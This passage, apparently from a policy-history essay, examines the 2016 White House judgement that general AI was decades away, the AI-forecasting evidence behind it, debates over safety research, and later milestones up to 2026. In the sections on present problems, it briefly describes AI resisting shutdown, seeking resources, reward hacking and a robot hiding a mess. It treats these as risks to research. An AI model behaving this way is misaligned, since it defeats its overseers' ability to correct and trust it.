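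Mullins also co-wrote a journal article based on the same research, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). It tested nine features of a forecast and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy reports that forecasters who extrapolated measured trends did better on timing than those who relied on opinion. Müller and Bostrom's survey and the consensus that the White House reported were both based on opinion.

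The comparison with a coin is less clear for forecasts that name a year. A coin gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, but the success rate of a randomly guessed year depends on how many years either side the assessor accepts. In its review *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that makes such forecasts itself, finds the comparison with random guesses in Fye and colleagues' article unconvincing.

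The reviewer's main complaint was that old forecasts are hard to score. A 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 prediction that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is harder, because it is unclear whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so an assessor cannot tell a bold guess from a cautious one. Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from for some of the same reasons.

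Fye and colleagues found that forecasts in government documents needed more interpretation than other forecasts but came true about as often. The phrase "at least decades," for example, needs interpretation because it gives neither a latest date nor a probability.

The officials also misreported the footnote's other source, the review of 95 predictions about AI. They wrote that most of the predictions put general AI within 20 years, but in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) found only that a little over a third put it 15 to 25 years away. In an earlier paper on the same data, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported that 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts, or 36 percent of the total, predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years.

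The review's other findings gave more reason to doubt expert forecasts than the one the officials chose. Among predicted dates up to 2100, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life, which counts against a popular theory that researchers expect general AI just in time to save them from death.

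Armstrong and colleagues thought there were good reasons for this poor record. Experts judge well when they do similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Someone who predicts general AI in 25 years may have retired before anyone can check. The researchers also distinguished work that needs only effort, which project managers can estimate fairly well, from work that needs a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that has been open since the nineteenth century. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that readers should treat timeline predictions in general as "containing little useful information".

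Müller and Bostrom's results may have the same fault. Their overall median of 2040 was 27 years after they finished the survey, and they noted themselves that predictions tend to fall about 25 years ahead no matter when people are asked. The most-cited authors' date was 37 years ahead, which fits the pattern less well.

Surveys have one advantage over published predictions, because people who choose to publish a date may be more excited about the subject than their colleagues. In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, fewer than one in five expected human-level machines within 20 years, and a quarter expected them to take more than 50. The field's record of excessive optimism therefore partly reflects who chose to publish predictions.

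### A late date or an unknown one

If expert forecasts are nearly worthless, officials could not use that fact to show that general AI was at least decades away. It would weaken the case for 2040, but that is not evidence for a later date such as 2080.

By 2012, the only forecasts that could have been proved wrong were those that predicted general AI would arrive before then. A 1970 forecast that it would arrive in 2060 could not yet have been proved wrong, even if the true date turned out to be 2030. Any list of failed forecasts up to 2012 will therefore contain only forecasts that were too early, however the forecasts as a whole turn out. The officials might have argued that researchers kept predicting general AI too early, so a careful reader should move their dates later. That argument has some merit, but such a list is weak evidence for it.

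In the larger study of technology forecasts, which covered events that had since happened, Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait about as often as they underestimated it. Sceptics of AI have made mistakes too. Armstrong and colleagues recount that Dreyfus foresaw in 1965 that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of human language and that the optimism of the time would fade. He also suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, but they later beat the best human players at chess.

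Admitting ignorance can even raise the probability that someone should give to an early date. Suppose a person's best guess for general AI is 2050, and the uncertainty around it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 years, so that about two-thirds of the probability lies between 2040 and 2060. The chance of arrival before 2036 is then about 8 percent, which is fairly close to "very unlikely". If this person then reads that expert dates are unreliable and widens the standard deviation to 26 years, the spread that Armstrong and colleagues found, the chance of arrival before 2036 rises to more than 20 percent, even after ruling out the years already past. The chance of arrival after 2070 also rises, from about 2 percent to more than 20 percent. The evidence in footnote 45 therefore fits the officials' own range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away, much better than their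 sentence about a consensus.

### The "private-sector expert community"

The officials attributed the consensus to "the private-sector expert community", but it is unclear whom they meant. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for their academic discipline, not their employer, so their survey cannot show what people who worked at companies thought. Of those who named a discipline, 107 were computer scientists and 20 were philosophers.

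The phrase may mean experts outside the federal government, including university professors. This is the more natural reading, because the same sentence says that a government committee agreed with them. If the officials relied on their workshops and public consultation, the consensus was only an impression and much weaker evidence than the surveys, whose questions and numbers anyone can inspect.

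If the phrase meant people in technology companies, the officials had even less evidence. The main report quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying the company was "in early days" with machine learning, which is a remark about products. It recommended that industry keep the government informed about progress, including the likelihood of reaching important milestones soon, and warned that competition might make company laboratories more secretive. Officials would have had less need to ask for this information if they had already known what the companies expected. A company may also tell a government that general AI is distant because it fears regulation, or near because it is raising money.

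The claim would have been accurate if it had said only that most experts outside government expected general AI to take more than 20 years. The officials had good evidence for that in October 2016. But a survey they cited gave evidence that many leading researchers saw perhaps a one-in-four chance that it would come sooner.

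## Whether a distant date was a good reason, or the real reason, to set superintelligence aside

Even if the White House officials were right that general AI was at least decades away, governments might still have needed to act on superintelligence in 2016, because some dangers take decades to prepare for. Much of the officials' argument for doing little holds up. But it may not explain their decision, since people can decide something for one reason and defend it with another.

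### The argument that policy would be the same either way

The National Science and Technology Council reasoned in four steps:

1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same" policies whether or not the fears of superintelligence are justified.
3. The best way to get ready for the speculative long-term risks is to deal with the milder risks that already exist, in security, privacy and safety, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
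4. Concerns about superintelligence should therefore have "little impact on current policy".

The second step depends on the first, although it seems to make the first unnecessary. The officials claimed that a government should do the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. That can be true only while the danger is still far off. If the fears were justified and general AI was six years away, a government would probably want emergency research, inspections of laboratories and urgent talks with other countries. It would want none of these if the fears were unfounded.

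The officials also stated their conclusion in a stronger and a weaker form. They first wrote that superintelligence should have little impact on policy. A few lines later, they wrote that prudence called for "some attention" to it but that it should not be "the main driver" of AI policy. The weaker claim is much easier to accept. For example, a concern that took up a tenth of the government's AI budget would have more than a little impact without being close to the main driver.

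In *Review of “Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence”*, Alan Bundy (2017), an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, wrote that the officials had wisely ignored the singularity, because it was a long way off if it came at all and the immediate actions should be the same in any case. He called existing systems "idiot savants", superb at one narrow task, and saw no sign that the disappointing progress in general AI would improve in the foreseeable future. That is a reason to think the singularity was distant, but he only repeated the officials' claim that the immediate actions should be the same. The officials had not supported that claim either, since they never listed the policies that would suit a world in which fears about superintelligence were justified.

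### Where worried and sceptical respondents agreed

The best evidence for the second step comes from the public comments the White House collected while preparing the report. According to the White House's *Public input and next steps future artificial intelligence* (2016), officials wanted advice on how the United States could best prepare for the future of AI. OSTP's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) allowed less than four weeks for replies and limited them to 2,000 words. The replies, published as OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), range from one-line jokes to detailed research proposals.

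The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on keeping very capable AI safe, later reprinted some of the comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. In one, Stephen Smith wrote for the AAAI that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and that nobody should curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat". Yet he also called for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, with funding for research. He wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them, and gave the "arms race" for speed in financial trading as an example of the danger.

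Nick Bostrom replied on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute and a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre. He took superintelligence much more seriously than Smith did, and thought that without research on safety and control, accidents with sufficiently advanced systems could pose serious risks to society. But he too asked mainly for research money. He wrote that regulating AI because of these concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were not nearly powerful enough to pose such a threat and might not be for decades.

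A prominent sceptic and the best-known author on the dangers of superintelligence gave the White House rather similar advice. This is good support for the officials' claim, and some evidence against the view that only complacency could have led them to recommend so little regulation.

The agreement had limits, because people who took superintelligence seriously also asked for things that others had little reason to want. Bostrom urged the subcommittee behind the report to work with groups that did horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of future developments. Another respondent, in the comments that OSTP published, wanted at least 5 percent of all AI funding to go to safety, robustness and related work. This respondent also wanted developers of very powerful AI to cooperate across companies and countries, because scientists who fear losing a race may neglect safety.

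The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, went further and proposed research on detecting powerful AI systems that their owners were hiding. Such systems would need a lot of electricity, computer chips and network capacity, and would have to interact with the world to learn, so inspectors might find them by these signs. A government that worried only about biased sentencing software or unsafe cars would have much less use for such a search.

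The phrase "almost exactly the same" therefore seems right about broad regulation but overstated about research budgets and monitoring. The officials might have replied that they had recommended some of both. But they did not say how much to spend on superintelligence research, which is what people who believed in the danger and people who did not would have disagreed about most.

### When preparation would have to start

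A late date and an uncertain date call for different plans. In its own submission, MIRI reported widespread disagreement among experts about how long the wait for general AI would be, and did not claim that it was near. It argued that, because nobody knew when the breakthroughs would come and researchers already had problems they could work on, "it is prudent to begin serious work". *MIRI update and fundraising case*, an appeal for donations, allows that AI smarter than people could be 15 years away, or 150.

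The survey that the White House cited gave 2040 as the median date for high-level machine intelligence. If making general AI safe took 15 years of research, a government that planned for the median would start in 2025 and, because the date is uncertain, have an even chance of finishing too late.

The same survey gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2022. To be ready by then, the government would have had to start in 2007, nine years before the White House published its report. If it started in 2016, it would have six years to do 15 years of work, so researchers would have to go two and a half times as fast. If they kept to the normal pace, they would finish in 2031. A straight line between the survey's dates gives the chance that the machine arrives before they finish:

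| Research starts | Research finishes | Chance of arrival first, all respondents | Chance of arrival first, most-cited authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2022 | 10% | under 10% |
| 2016 | 2031 | 30% | 21% |
| 2025 | 2040 | 50% | 35% |

On the first set of figures, waiting from 2016 to 2025 adds 20 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared, or a little over two points a year. The most-cited authors gave later dates, but on their figures the same delay still adds about 14 points.

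Even the officials' own forecast left little time to prepare. They thought general AI very unlikely before October 2036. If the research takes 15 years, a government that wanted to be ready by then had to start by 2021. On these assumptions, the work had to start under the next president and could not be left to a later generation, even if general AI was "at least decades away."

The example's weak point is its assumption that the research takes 15 years. If it takes five, a government that plans for 2040 can wait until 2035 to start, and one that plans for 2022 can wait until 2017. Nobody in 2016 knew how long it would take to make general AI safe, or whether more time would be enough.

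A second difficulty is that early research may prove useless. Someone who worked on AI safety in the 1980s would probably have studied programs built from "if-then" rules, and much of that work would not apply to deep learning. MIRI replied to this doubt with examples from mathematics. Probability theory is far older than modern machine learning, yet researchers use it to prove what their systems will do. MIRI hoped that basic research on how an ideal reasoner should behave would be useful in the same way, whatever form general AI took.

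Early work can be worth doing even if it is only partly useful. Suppose researchers will learn only in 2026 what general AI will look like, and would then need 15 years to finish their work. Suppose also that each year of work before 2026 is worth half a year of work afterwards. If they start in 2016, they will have done the equivalent of five years' work by 2026 and will finish in 2036 instead of 2041. They would save no time if the early work were worth nothing, but a small research programme costs little compared with the possible harm, so starting early seems worthwhile.

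President Obama suggested another reason for waiting, that people would have warning. In a part of his *WIRED* interview that MIRI reprinted, he thought it prudent to look for signs of general AI. If it took three or five decades to arrive, he said, later generations would notice it approaching and work out what to do. This works only if the warning is long enough to prepare, and ten years would be too short for a problem that takes 15 years to solve. *MIRI update and fundraising case* raises the worry that progress will speed up as AI gets close to human ability, leaving little time to change the direction of research once general AI is clearly near.

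Some respondents also pointed out how much was at stake. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher, recalled that I. J. Good had tried to estimate the economic value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much. He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect might be harmful. Anyone who accepts even a small part of this estimate has a reason to spend some money early.

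The officials accepted part of the case for an early start, because they recommended research on long-term capabilities. The lead-time argument therefore counts against how little of this research they proposed more than against the proposal itself. It also counts against anyone who read "decades away" and concluded that nothing had to be done yet.

### Whether present problems are good practice

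The third step of the White House argument assumes that a government can learn to manage superintelligence by managing smaller problems first. Bostrom's submission gives this idea more support than one might expect. He recommended four research topics that he called "shovel ready", meaning that researchers could start on them at once:

- **Scalable oversight:** getting a system to behave as intended when people can check its work only rarely.
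- **Interruptibility:** removing a system's incentive to resist being stopped.
- **Reward hacking:** preventing a system from earning its reward by an unintended shortcut, such as causing problems so that it can solve them.
- **Value learning:** working out what people want from how they behave, even though people are not perfectly rational.

Several of these problems already existed on a small scale. Alex Kozak of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects, gave the example of a cleaning robot that covers up a mess instead of cleaning it. The robot follows its instructions without doing what its owner wanted. People feared the same behavior from a superintelligent machine. Smith thought losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, so engineers could learn a lot from safety work in other fields. If he was right, the officials' third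 step is sound.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave a reason to think that very capable systems would be different, in a passage that MIRI quoted at length. If a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a company might tell a system to plan lorry routes with the shortest delivery times. If the objective leaves out noise, which the company also cares about, and a road past a hospital saves a minute, the system will send every lorry past the hospital at night.

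A manager can correct this mistake the next morning. But Russell also argued that any sufficiently capable system would prefer to keep running and to acquire resources, because both would help it complete its task. A route planner has no way to resist the manager, so working with one cannot fully prepare people for a system that could.

Russell's argument does not depend on when such a system arrives, because the fault lies in how people write objectives and would be the same in 2030 or 2130. A distant date for general AI is therefore a poor reason to think the problem is unreal, and researchers can study the fault before the dangerous system exists.

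Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI, wrote that in machine learning it is often faster to build something and see what happens than to work out the result in advance. This habit is useful with present systems, but it worried him because he thought it would be the wrong way to build the first superintelligent machine. He wanted researchers to think like security experts, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems.

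On balance, the third step holds for research on the safety of existing AI, much of which would probably be useful later. It is less convincing for some of the other risks on the officials' list. For example, a government that gets good at protecting medical records will have learned little about how to stop a machine that resists being shut down.

### The danger of writing rules too early

The officials' case for restraint is strongest on regulation, because nobody in 2016 could describe the technology that the rules would cover. A lawmaker who wanted to control advanced AI in 1985 might sensibly have required companies to give inspectors a complete list of their program's "if-then" rules. A deep learning system has no such list, only a very large number of adjustable parameters, so the law would have either banned deep learning by accident or failed to cover it.

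Engine, a group that represents start-ups, warned in the comments OSTP published that restrictions might make AI less safe. Many systems improve as people use them, so a rule that delays their use could also delay the improvements. This is a fair point about self-driving cars, but it applies poorly to superintelligence, because the people who feared superintelligence thought the first serious failure might be impossible to correct.

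MIRI also recommended against broad regulation, because experts were so uncertain about the future of AI and because the research might save lives and solve social problems in the meantime. For the long term, it proposed giving developers incentives to cooperate, so that none would cut corners to finish first.

Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, disagreed about rules and proposed giving the public a right to know the purpose and methods of every advanced AI system. He thought AI would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people. If rich people could buy larger artificial brains and use them to become richer, he wrote, a few very intelligent brains would leave everyone else behind, and natural humans would no longer understand the most important policy discussions.

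Lawmakers can require disclosure of a system's purpose without knowing how future systems will work. Hibbard answered the objection that criminals might learn from published methods by pointing to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which had shown that respectable companies could hide wrongdoing in secret software. He expected companies and armed forces to complain that openness helped their competitors, and he thought the government should defend the public's right to know against them. His proposal still requires someone to decide which systems count as "advanced", so part of the problem of describing a technology before it exists remains.

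The danger of premature rules is a good reason not to write detailed rules, but it doesn't count against research or preparing institutions that can act later. The respondent who wanted 5 percent of funding for safety similarly suggested that governments set up economic support for displaced workers before they needed it, keep it at or near zero, and raise it quickly if jobs began to disappear. A small office for the safety of very capable AI could have worked the same way, starting with a few staff and adding more if progress was faster than expected.

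MIRI welcomed the White House report when it came out. It called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on general AI "reasonable", although it had just quoted the sentence about "little impact on current policy". MIRI had a reason to be polite if it hoped to influence the government, but its praise also fits what it had asked for, which was technical research and no broad regulation. It had wanted officials to take the subject seriously, and they had discussed it in an official report and recommended research on it.

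### Whether the date explains the decision

The bodies that set superintelligence aside did not all say that general AI was distant, so belief in a distant date may not have been the real reason. The White House gave a date and an argument. The Government Office for Science gave neither in a paper that left out superintelligence and looked three to five years ahead. The UK government's 2021 strategy acknowledged the long-term risk from general AI with the wrong goals, but gave no year for its arrival.

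The two American documents of October 2016 both put general AI decades away, but only the research plan called for work on self-improving systems. The same belief about the date was therefore consistent with different responses.

Different contacts may explain part of the difference. Bostrom told the White House that his institute had informally advised several governments and companies in the past year, including IARPA. IARPA's director, Jason Matheny, helped lead the work on the research plan. So one of the plan's leaders ran an agency that had heard the case for long-term safety, though this does not prove that Bostrom's advice led to the plan's paragraph on the subject.

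Bostrom's list also included the UK prime minister's office, so at least some people at the centre of the British government had heard about the risk before the Government Office for Science published its paper. The paper's omission of the subject is therefore not evidence that nobody in government knew about it.

DeepMind's reply to the White House shows that a company could leave superintelligence out of a submission even when its founders were worried about it. Bostrom named two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, among the experts who shared the long-term concerns. The reply covered health data, bias, privacy and autonomous weapons. Its only long-range forecast was that AI would need "several decades" to begin taking account of the social and cultural context that people use in their judgements.

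There is more direct evidence that the date mattered to the White House. Obama said in the *WIRED* interview that general AI was still a reasonably long way away, and he connected the long wait with the idea that later generations could deal with it. The officials' argument also works only if the danger lies beyond the near to medium term, so they could hardly have made it if they had expected general AI in 2026.

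The people involved also had other reasons. Felten doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion. Without one, machines would keep improving gradually and people would have time to react, so someone with his view might give superintelligence a low priority even if general AI were only ten years away. Furman, the president's chief economist, worried that the country had too little AI, so he would have seen a clear drawback to any policy that slowed it down, no matter when general AI was expected.

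The distant date was most likely a real reason for the White House's low priority, but probably not the only one. It was a better reason for a small effort than for no effort. Nothing in the Government Office for Science's paper supports the same explanation, and its short horizon is enough to explain what it left out.

### Other explanations

Fear of ridicule may have played a part, since anyone who raised the subject risked sounding as if they were describing a film. One member of the public asked the White House whether its staff had seen *Terminator*, and another welcomed "our new arificial overlords". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Officials who read these comments had reason to be careful about their tone, but the National Science and Technology Council still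 wrote openly that humans might become extinct in the worst scenario.

The officials had written that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Hibbard thought a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew they were understating AI's likely effects and did so "to avoid alarming the public". He gave no evidence for this, and the sentence about extinction also counts against it, because officials who wanted to avoid alarm would probably have left it out.

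The same officials also had present harms to consider. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton told them that the harms of AI went far beyond "clichés of robot rebellions". It described software that predicted whether defendants would reoffend and wrongly marked black defendants as high risk twice as often as white ones. A truck driver wrote that automation would destroy his job. Officials could identify the people affected, and those people could complain.

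Governments also had few usable tools for dealing with superintelligence. American regulators already had rules for cars and aircraft that they could adapt to AI, but no agency was responsible for machines more intelligent than people. *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (Cath, Wachter and colleagues, 2017), which compared the White House report with the House of Commons committee's report and a draft by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, found something similar in Europe. According to the paper, the European draft focused on who should pay when a robot causes damage because the EU had the power to regulate this area.

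Cath and colleagues thought that the three reports dealt adequately with many ethical, social and economic issues, but that none had a long-term strategy or a clear vision of the society AI should help build. They thought the White House wanted a limited role for government because it saw AI mainly as a source of innovation and growth. They also thought companies had led the discussion for a decade while governments were "unwilling or unable" to lead it.

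Their criticism was not specifically about superintelligence. If governments lacked a long-term strategy even for the AI that people were already using, their lack of one for superintelligence needs no special explanation. Bundy, who approved of setting the singularity aside, similarly complained that the officials had avoided some of the harder issues or left them to somebody else. His examples were mass unemployment and autonomous weapons, which nobody thought were safely decades away.

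## The plan to watch for signs of general AI, and how the judgement has held up

In 2016 the White House gave superintelligence little weight, which was safe only if somebody would notice general AI getting closer. Its main report therefore included a plan to watch for signs. Later administrations seem to have let most of the plan lapse, although one of the signs had clearly appeared by 2020. The officials' forecast covers the 20 years to October 2036, so half of that time is still to come.

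### Recommendations 10 to 12

The National Science and Technology Council gave the main job of monitoring AI to its subcommittee on machine learning and AI, which had written the report. In Recommendation 10, officials asked the subcommittee to report regularly to senior members of the administration, especially about milestones. They also asked it to revise the list of milestones as knowledge advanced and expert opinion changed, and to consider informing the public "when appropriate".

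Recommendation 11 was for the government to watch AI in other countries for early warning of any advance that warranted a change in American policy. Recommendation 12 was for companies to keep the government informed, including about any milestone they were likely to reach soon.

The officials suggested watching for signs of general AI by surveying experts often enough to see their opinions change, and by running prediction markets, where people have a financial reason to be accurate. They also cited research that had predicted new technologies from trends in publications and patents.

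Repeating a survey of AI researchers can be useful even if the dates they predict are wrong. A government that plans for their date will be unprepared if they always guess ten years too late. But if their median guess falls from 2050 to 2040 between two surveys, the government learns that something has changed their minds and can ask them what it was.

### The three kinds of milestone

During the workshops and other meetings, officials asked researchers how the government could tell that general AI was approaching. Their answers fell into three groups:

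- **Broader, less structured tasks:** narrow systems gradually take on more until one system can handle a wide range of loosely defined work. The example was a housecleaning robot as capable as a person at all the routine cleaning in a home.
- **One method in place of several:** AI in 2016 used separate methods for different kinds of problem. The milestone would be a single method that could handle problems which had previously needed several.
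- **Specific technical advances:** researchers solve a hard problem that opens a new way forward. They most often mentioned *transfer learning*, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another faster. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

Each answer assumes a different route to general AI, so a milestone that impressed one researcher might mean little to another. For example, someone who thought general AI needed a few deep discoveries would not see a better cleaning robot as much evidence that it was near.

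The officials also didn't say how far a milestone should change the forecast. Suppose an official in 2016 gave general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, or odds of 1 to 9, and thought successful transfer learning by 2020 was four times as likely if general AI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't. When the milestone was reached, the odds would rise to 4 to 9, a chance of about 31 percent. If the milestone was one and a half times as likely instead of four, the chance would rise to about 14 percent. Two officials could therefore agree that a milestone had been reached and still disagree about whether policy should change.

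### What became of the monitoring

The subcommittee had little time to carry out its new job. Its charter ran from 6 May 2016 to 31 July 2017, according to *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by its co-chair, Garris. That left less than ten months after the report came out, and the Obama administration was in office for only three of them.

One of the seven functions Garris listed for the subcommittee was to report to federal officials on uses of AI in government and on "development and practice in private sector", which was broad enough to cover milestones. In his slides, he mentioned monitoring milestones when summarising the 2016 report, but did not assess whether researchers had reached any. By then Daniel Oates of the State Department had replaced Ed Felten as the other co-chair.

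The subcommittee was active again by June 2018, when NITRD described it as "recently reconstituted". Under Obama it had belonged to a wider technology committee, according to the White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology*. It now worked for a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the government's most senior research officials. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) called the subcommittee the new committee's "operations and implementation arm".

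The National Science and Technology Council's charter for the Select Committee lists five functions: coordinating research planning, advising on priorities, encouraging programmes that helped competitiveness and jobs, improving access to government data and computers, and working with other committees. None of these involves tracking milestones or general AI. The charter allows the committee to take occasional advice from private-sector groups, so companies could have reported their progress that way, but it contains no request for such reports.

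The Select Committee did some tracking, but of federal research rather than signs of general AI. At its second meeting, in November 2018, members discussed how to track the implementation of the federal research plan, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). NITRD's *2016–2019 Progress Report* similarly describes the progress of federal research, arranged by strategy and sector. Tracking of this kind could show that an agency had carried out the plan but miss an important advance made by a company. Under President Biden, the committee was still responsible for setting research priorities and coordinating agencies, according to The White House's *Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*.

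Some people in Washington were still interested in general AI. The day before the Select Committee first met, two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology were due to hold a hearing that was partly about the difference between narrow and general AI.

No updated list of milestones seems to have been published between 2017 and 2022. Someone may still have kept one, because Recommendation 10 allowed the subcommittee to report to senior officials in private. But the charter doesn't mention such reports, and it probably would have if the new administration had wanted them.

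### The 2019 research plan

In June 2019 the Trump administration updated the federal research plan. The National Science and Technology Council repeated that most AI researchers believed general AI was "still decades away", but this judgement dated from 2016. The council had reprinted that year's text of all seven original strategies, with new material in shaded boxes above it, and warned that some of the old details might be out of date.

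When the update reprinted the sentence saying general AI was "decades away", the forecast moved from after about 2036 to after about 2039, although nobody had given a reason for the change. The date would have moved later again each time officials reprinted the sentence.

In the new material on long-term research, the officials called general-purpose AI a "long-term goal" and gave no date for it. They wrote that powerful new systems had continued to appear since 2016, mostly for well-defined tasks such as reading medical images and grading cancers. They concluded, as the 2016 task force had, that general-purpose AI would need sustained research alongside this work.

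In a footnote, the officials also cited a sign of faster progress. *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by OpenAI, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. This trend was useful evidence for anyone monitoring the field. The officials cited it to support a general point about investing in data, hardware and security.

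Nearly 50 people and organisations commented on the old plan, and none asked the government to drop any of its strategies. The update therefore kept the heading on long-term safety and value alignment. Research on the dangers of general AI remained an official aim, but the plan to watch for its arrival seems to have lapsed.

### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. In a January 2021 draft of its final report, the commission wrote that "forecasting the future of AI is difficult". As evidence, it noted that five years earlier few people would have predicted programs that wrote text almost indistinguishable from a person's. It cited the paper on GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in 2020.

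Five years before the draft, in early 2016, the White House was about to begin work on its own report. So the commission had noticed the kind of surprise that the monitoring plan was meant to catch. But in its account of the technology, it did not connect GPT-3 with the 2016 milestones, and it described existing machine learning systems as trained for narrow tasks and poor at related ones.

The final report, published that March, has a passage headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". NSCAI's *AI in Context* described the abilities of AI systems to date as "narrow and deep" and fundamentally different from human ones. It added that even the most capable systems lacked what people think of as common sense. This was a fair description of GPT-3, which could write a fluent paragraph and then make an absurd mistake about everyday objects.

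The commission paid close attention to other countries, as Recommendation 11 had proposed. But it watched China mainly as a competitor for talent, computer chips and markets, whereas the White House in 2016 had wanted early warning of any advances abroad.

By 2024 some official advisers wanted the government to pursue general AI directly. That November, MeriTalk reported that the first of 32 recommendations from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to general AI. The commission defined general AI as a system that is at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". This is a stricter test than the White House's, which requires only the ability of an ordinary person. The recommendation suggests that the commission expected general AI in much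 less than 50 years, since a government would be unlikely to start a race to something that far off, although a fear of losing to China could also explain it.

### How language models compare with the milestones

The easiest milestone to judge is the use of one method in place of several. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict what came next in a very large amount of text. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that it could translate, answer questions, correct grammar and do simple sums. A user typed in a few examples of a task and the model continued the pattern, without any change to its parameters.

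The White House had argued that general AI was far off partly because each problem seemed to need its own method. GPT-3, released less than four years after the report, was strong evidence against that argument.

Garris's slides provide another test, because they list the differences he saw between narrow and general AI. He wrote that narrow AI learns from thousands of labelled examples and can't transfer its knowledge to other tasks, while general AI would learn from a few examples or from unstructured data and would transfer what it knew. GPT-3 was closer to his description of general AI on both points, but it was far from having the "full range of human cognitive abilities", which he also listed. For example, it got about 80 percent of three-digit additions right but only about 10 percent of five-digit ones, while a child who has learned the method can do both.

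GPT-3 also went a long way towards the transfer learning milestone. About 93 percent of the words in its training text were English, yet it could translate French, German and Romanian into English fairly well. It was worse at translating out of English, as one would expect given that far less of its training text was in the other languages.

A sceptic could object that GPT-3 had read some French, translations and poetry, so it may have learned each skill directly from examples. The 2016 researchers wanted a system to learn one task and then use that knowledge on a different one. Testing this properly requires tasks that the system could not have seen in training.

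The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of general reasoning, published ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. People can solve all the environments. The best AI score at launch was 0.5 percent, and six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's standard set-up. Systems in late 2026 can evidently transfer a good deal of what they know to new problems, although developers who have seen the public examples may also have prepared their systems for this kind of game.

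The milestone of broader, less structured tasks is harder to judge. A language model can give advice about housework but can't do the physical work. AI Watch put the most general kind of cleaning robot at the lowest level of readiness in 2020. There is no good public evidence that any robot has since matched a person at the full range of housework, so this example still seems out of reach.

It may also have been a poor example, since the White House definition leaves out physical work. Computer work fits the definition better. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. By May 2026 it put the figure at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said it could not reliably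 measure anything longer with its current tasks.

These tasks are mostly about software and have a clear right answer, unlike much office work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and companies have since released stronger models, but it suggests that the agents were better at carrying out research than at judging its quality.

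AI reached one of the three milestones in 2020, partly reached a second that year and more fully by 2026, and has reached the third only for some computer work. A subcommittee still keeping the list would have had something important to report by the end of 2020. If general AI then arrived in 2032, the government would have had about 12 years' warning. That is less than a generation, though President Obama had thought that later generations would see general AI coming and work out what to do.

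### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Some people think general AI has already arrived. When OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it wrote that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", meaning the test had become too easy to measure further progress. The Spanish newspaper *Expansión* headlined an article "AGI has arrived".

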